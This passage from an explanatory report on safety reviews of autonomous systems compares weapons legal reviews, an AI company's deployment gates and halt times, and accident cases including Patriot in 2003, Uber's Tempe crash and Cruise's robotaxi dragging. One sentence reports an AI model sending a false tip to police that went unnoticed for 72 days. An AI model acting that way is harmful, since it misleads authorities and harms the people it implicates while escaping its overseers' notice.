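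A legal review depends on the information engineers provide. A lawyer can say whether firing at a boat based on two sensor readings could be lawful, but needs this launcher's error rates to say whether it could lawfully do so. The 10-day target in the counter-drone memo starts only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so a lawyer who has no test results from fog can fairly reply that the 10 days haven't started. Retraining the classifier may invalidate the legal conclusion, as it may the safety conclusion.

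British policy is stricter than American policy on paper. It requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, whereas Horowitz emphasises that the US directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The practical difference may be small, because a British reviewer would still have to decide whether a commander's ten-minute permission counts as human involvement when the communications link is down.

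The United Nations talks haven't settled that question. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons, but the expert group's September 2026 report describes the weapons without creating a duty to review them. The forum works by consensus, so a few governments can block binding rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations favour a ban, which the United States does not support, and 58 states had endorsed a separate, non-binding US-led declaration on responsible military AI by November 2024.

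### The gates at an AI company

AI companies run their own reviews, and for an agent that controls a power grid, one of these may be the only specialist review before the customer's. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says a model needs one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, the same kind of written argument as the harbour's assurance case. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

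The stages resemble the harbour's staged approvals, and the main difference is who decides. The officials in the Pentagon's senior review work outside the weapon's programme, though in the same department, while OpenAI controls the gates for a model it wants to sell. A utility that buys the model should ask to see the supplier's safety case and then write another for its own grid, because the supplier's case can't cover switches the supplier has never seen.

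A measured halt time is better than a promise of "rapid shutdown" because a test can show whether the system meets it. Whether 35 seconds is quick enough depends on what the model controls. At the harbour, an interceptor that takes 10 seconds to reach its target would have hit it 25 seconds before the halt took effect. A grid could lose several districts in 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds are also counted from the order, so they leave out the time it takes someone to notice the problem. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. Anyone reviewing an agent with catastrophic authority should therefore set a single time limit that runs from the first wrong action until the agent can no longer act, and test it without warning the people who are supposed to notice.

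## Learn from systems where the conflict reached the field

Real systems have gone into service with the same unresolved conflict as the harbour example, and people have died. The record is detailed for the Patriot missile system and two automated cars, but much less so for a US Navy test and an air strike in Iran.

### Patriot, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system met its requirement to shoot down ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none did any damage. Patriot could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles.

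The Patriot system's main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's equipment answers a coded radio signal. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the IFF signal, got no answer and fired, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes.

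| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | The rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode |
| Crew time | The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Had they waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed |
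| Operating mode | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture |

The British inquiry calls the last item "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the launcher fired by itself. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

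The software counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a broken transponder made a friendly aircraft look more dangerous. The harbour's engineers face the same choice whenever they decide how to interpret a missing reply.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes how units kept the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless somebody stops it. They put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor searched for the missile but instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

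The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), relying on an official summary, reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts may be compatible, since an order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. But if Hawley is right, nobody intended to launch. The harbour's guard could make the same mistake by turning the key back on while the standing permission was in force.

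According to the Post, a second battery also reported the missile, which made everyone more confident. But Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. The second radar may therefore have helped cause the error it appeared to confirm.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval first. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

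The figures also show how an acceptance criterion can mislead. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot crews shot down two of them, or 1 in 20,500. The harbour's limit of 1 wrongful launch per 1,000 civilian boats, applied to sorties, would have allowed 41. Yet Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by US units, so 18% of them hit friends. The harbour's owners based their limit on an alert with 19 harmless tracks for each attacker, whereas Iraq had more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is 50 times as bad as missing a missile, nine successful interceptions justify at most 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18 wrongful ones. That would have required a limit of about

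0.18 ÷ 41,000 = 1 in 230,000.

Evidence for an earlier review already existed. The Defense Science Board reports that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Operational tests had also shown the software misclassifying tracks, but crews were not trained for this. Hawley says the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of confusing targets was much lower. Crews initially had guidance not to use the mode, but the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. That change of use would have been a good time for a new review.

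Scholars disagree about how preventable these accidents were. Some argue that very complex, fast systems will always fail in ways nobody foresees, others that well-trained organisations can catch most failures. Ding argues that both views leave out decisions made years earlier, when a system's developers got too little advice from its future users. His argument is convincing for the IFF problem, which users knew about, but weaker for the false missile track, which he accepts would have been hard to discover during development.

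Identifying friendly aircraft is still a problem. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* reports repeated IFF faults before an American cruiser fired on friendly jets over the Red Sea in December 2024. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) by CENTCOM, the US command for the region. CENTCOM did not name the weapon, and the cause was then under investigation.

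### Uber's test car, Tempe, 2018

Uber's automated test car had to brake for anything in its path, but its engineers worried that false alarms could make it brake violently for no reason. They therefore programmed the software to hold off braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it confirmed the hazard and looked for a way around it. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if the danger was real.

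On the night of 18 March 2018, the car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The times come from the official NTSB report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
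| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent and began the one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ended. The car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at 39 mph |

A reviewer could have found a flaw in the written rule without testing a car. The rule defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or more abruptly than a set limit. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the crash within those same limits. But by then it would be a second closer and need to brake even harder. The car would therefore never brake hard unless the hazard moved, the software had misjudged it, or there was a way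 around it. It also would not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Removing the pause would not have been enough, however. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 m from the woman. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8 m/s,

or about 18 mph, and given her about 0.4 seconds longer to get clear. But the limit on abrupt braking meant that the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With that limit still in force, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. More time went to waste earlier, in the 4.4 seconds between detecting her and recognising the danger.

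The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. But the design depended on the operator noticing the danger without help, because the car gave no warning when the pause began and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

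Uber had already removed other safeguards. It had cut the crew from two people to one, and it switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its own system working. In the simulations, the car missed her 17 times and hit her at less than 10 mph the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

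An earlier review could have exposed the flaw by asking one ordinary question: what would the car do if somebody crossed outside a crosswalk? Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and the company trained operators to expect them. The software still had no way to account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

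After the crash, Uber made the car keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and let it brake hard to make a crash less severe. Uber also put a second person back in the car and made Volvo's braking available.

### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

After a collision, a Cruise robotaxi with no one at the wheel had to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. In this case that meant pulling over to the side of the road. Before the car pulled over, its software had to determine what kind of collision it had been in, and did so without anyone's approval.

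Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline. Many of the timeline's most damaging details come from Cruise's consultants, who had little reason to exaggerate them.

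| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software ordered braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped with her underneath |
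| 1.83 | It began to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw that it was already moving |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The robotaxi was stationary for a twentieth of a second, so nobody had time to intervene. But it had no deadline like the harbour's. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and if remote staff had needed 30 seconds to look at the cameras, the car would have blocked a lane for that long. Another driver might have run into it, but Koopman is surely right that it should have needed approval before moving again.

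Koopman describes earlier friction with the city over robotaxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. That friction may have made clearing the lane seem urgent, but Koopman's account doesn't prove that it shaped this rule.

The robotaxi finally stopped because the woman's body was resisting its movement, which made one wheel spin, and the software treated the spin as a fault. The rule that triggered the stop was unrelated to detecting people. Without it, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

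A reviewer needed only to ask what the robotaxi should do when it has hit something and lost track of it, which did not require predicting the other car. Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the robotaxi to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on. It also found no hardware or software failure, so the robotaxi could have passed a test of whether each part worked as designed.

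California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says the state acted partly because the company did not disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. A company that conceals such a detail also keeps it from everyone else who has to review a similar rule.

### Navy drone boats, 2025

A drone boat has to keep going when nobody is steering it, but stop when its controls can't be trusted. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California, and that another manufacturer's boat had run into its side and vaulted over the deck.

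The reporting attributes the stall to a software glitch. It does not establish that a safety rule made the boat stop, so it doesn't show that a fail-safe created a new hazard. It also gives no timeline in seconds, so it is unclear how long the second boat had to react.

The collision shows that a stationary boat can still be in danger when other boats are moving around it. A review could have covered this with one test: engineers stop the first boat without warning and see whether the second avoids it. The harbour's owners should run the same test if they add patrol boats, because a boat that stops whenever the link fails could end up in the launcher's line of fire.

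### The Minab school strike, 2026

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, US forces had to strike many targets quickly and also make sure each was military. Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

People reportedly approved the strike, so the weapon did not choose its own target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

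No public timeline shows how long anybody spent on this target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every

86,400 ÷ 1,000 = 86 seconds,

but that says little about the time for each decision, because many teams work at once and may have chosen targets well before the war.

If the reports about old intelligence are right, another approver would have added little without newer information. Information about buildings stays valid longer than the harbour's 30-second confirmations, but reviewers could still have required an expiry date on each target's file and a new check of the site after that date. They could also have asked who was able to halt a strike after a warning. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell which of these checks already existed.

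### What the cases share, and where hindsight misleads

In the three well-documented cases, the people or the software largely followed their rules. The Tornado's crew died because soldiers applied the rules of engagement to a false classification. Uber's car waited and Cruise's car moved because they were designed to. Uber's operator is the clear exception, because she wasn't watching the road as her job required.

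In each case, a person was meant to provide some protection but had too little time or information. The Patriot crew had a minute but couldn't see the wider air picture. Uber's operator had several seconds to see the pedestrian, but the alarm came too late to help. Cruise's remote staff could see what was happening only after the robotaxi had begun to move. Better-trained people might have prevented the first two accidents, but they could not have stopped the third from starting.

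The cases do not support a general rule to wait or to act. Uber's car waited too long to brake, while Cruise's should have waited before pulling over. After Patriot shot down a Tornado jet, its commanders added a pause, and the next accident happened when someone ended that pause.

Hindsight makes the right choice look easier than it was. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crew had done what they were trained to do and probably didn't know they had fired at an aircraft. The Post reported that nobody would face discipline.

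Accident reports also leave out the times when a safeguard worked. Uber's pause looks indefensible beside a death, but its engineers might have feared sudden stops because other drivers had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in 18 months. The NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed unnecessary braking, so they don't justify the pause. Patriot's speed helped it stop nine missiles, but an inquiry into two lost aircraft gives that little weight.

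Naming one cause can mislead too. Quinn Emanuel's report correctly stresses that the San Francisco accident would not have happened if the other car had not hit the pedestrian first, but Cruise's engineers could control only what their own car did next.

The fairest way to judge an earlier review is by what people had written down before anyone was hurt. Patriot does worst by this test because exercises and operational tests had already exposed the faults. Hawley had also warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, although people tend to forget warnings of this kind that turn out to be wrong. Uber's training materials had covered people crossing outside crosswalks. The criticism of Cruise's rule depends more on hindsight.
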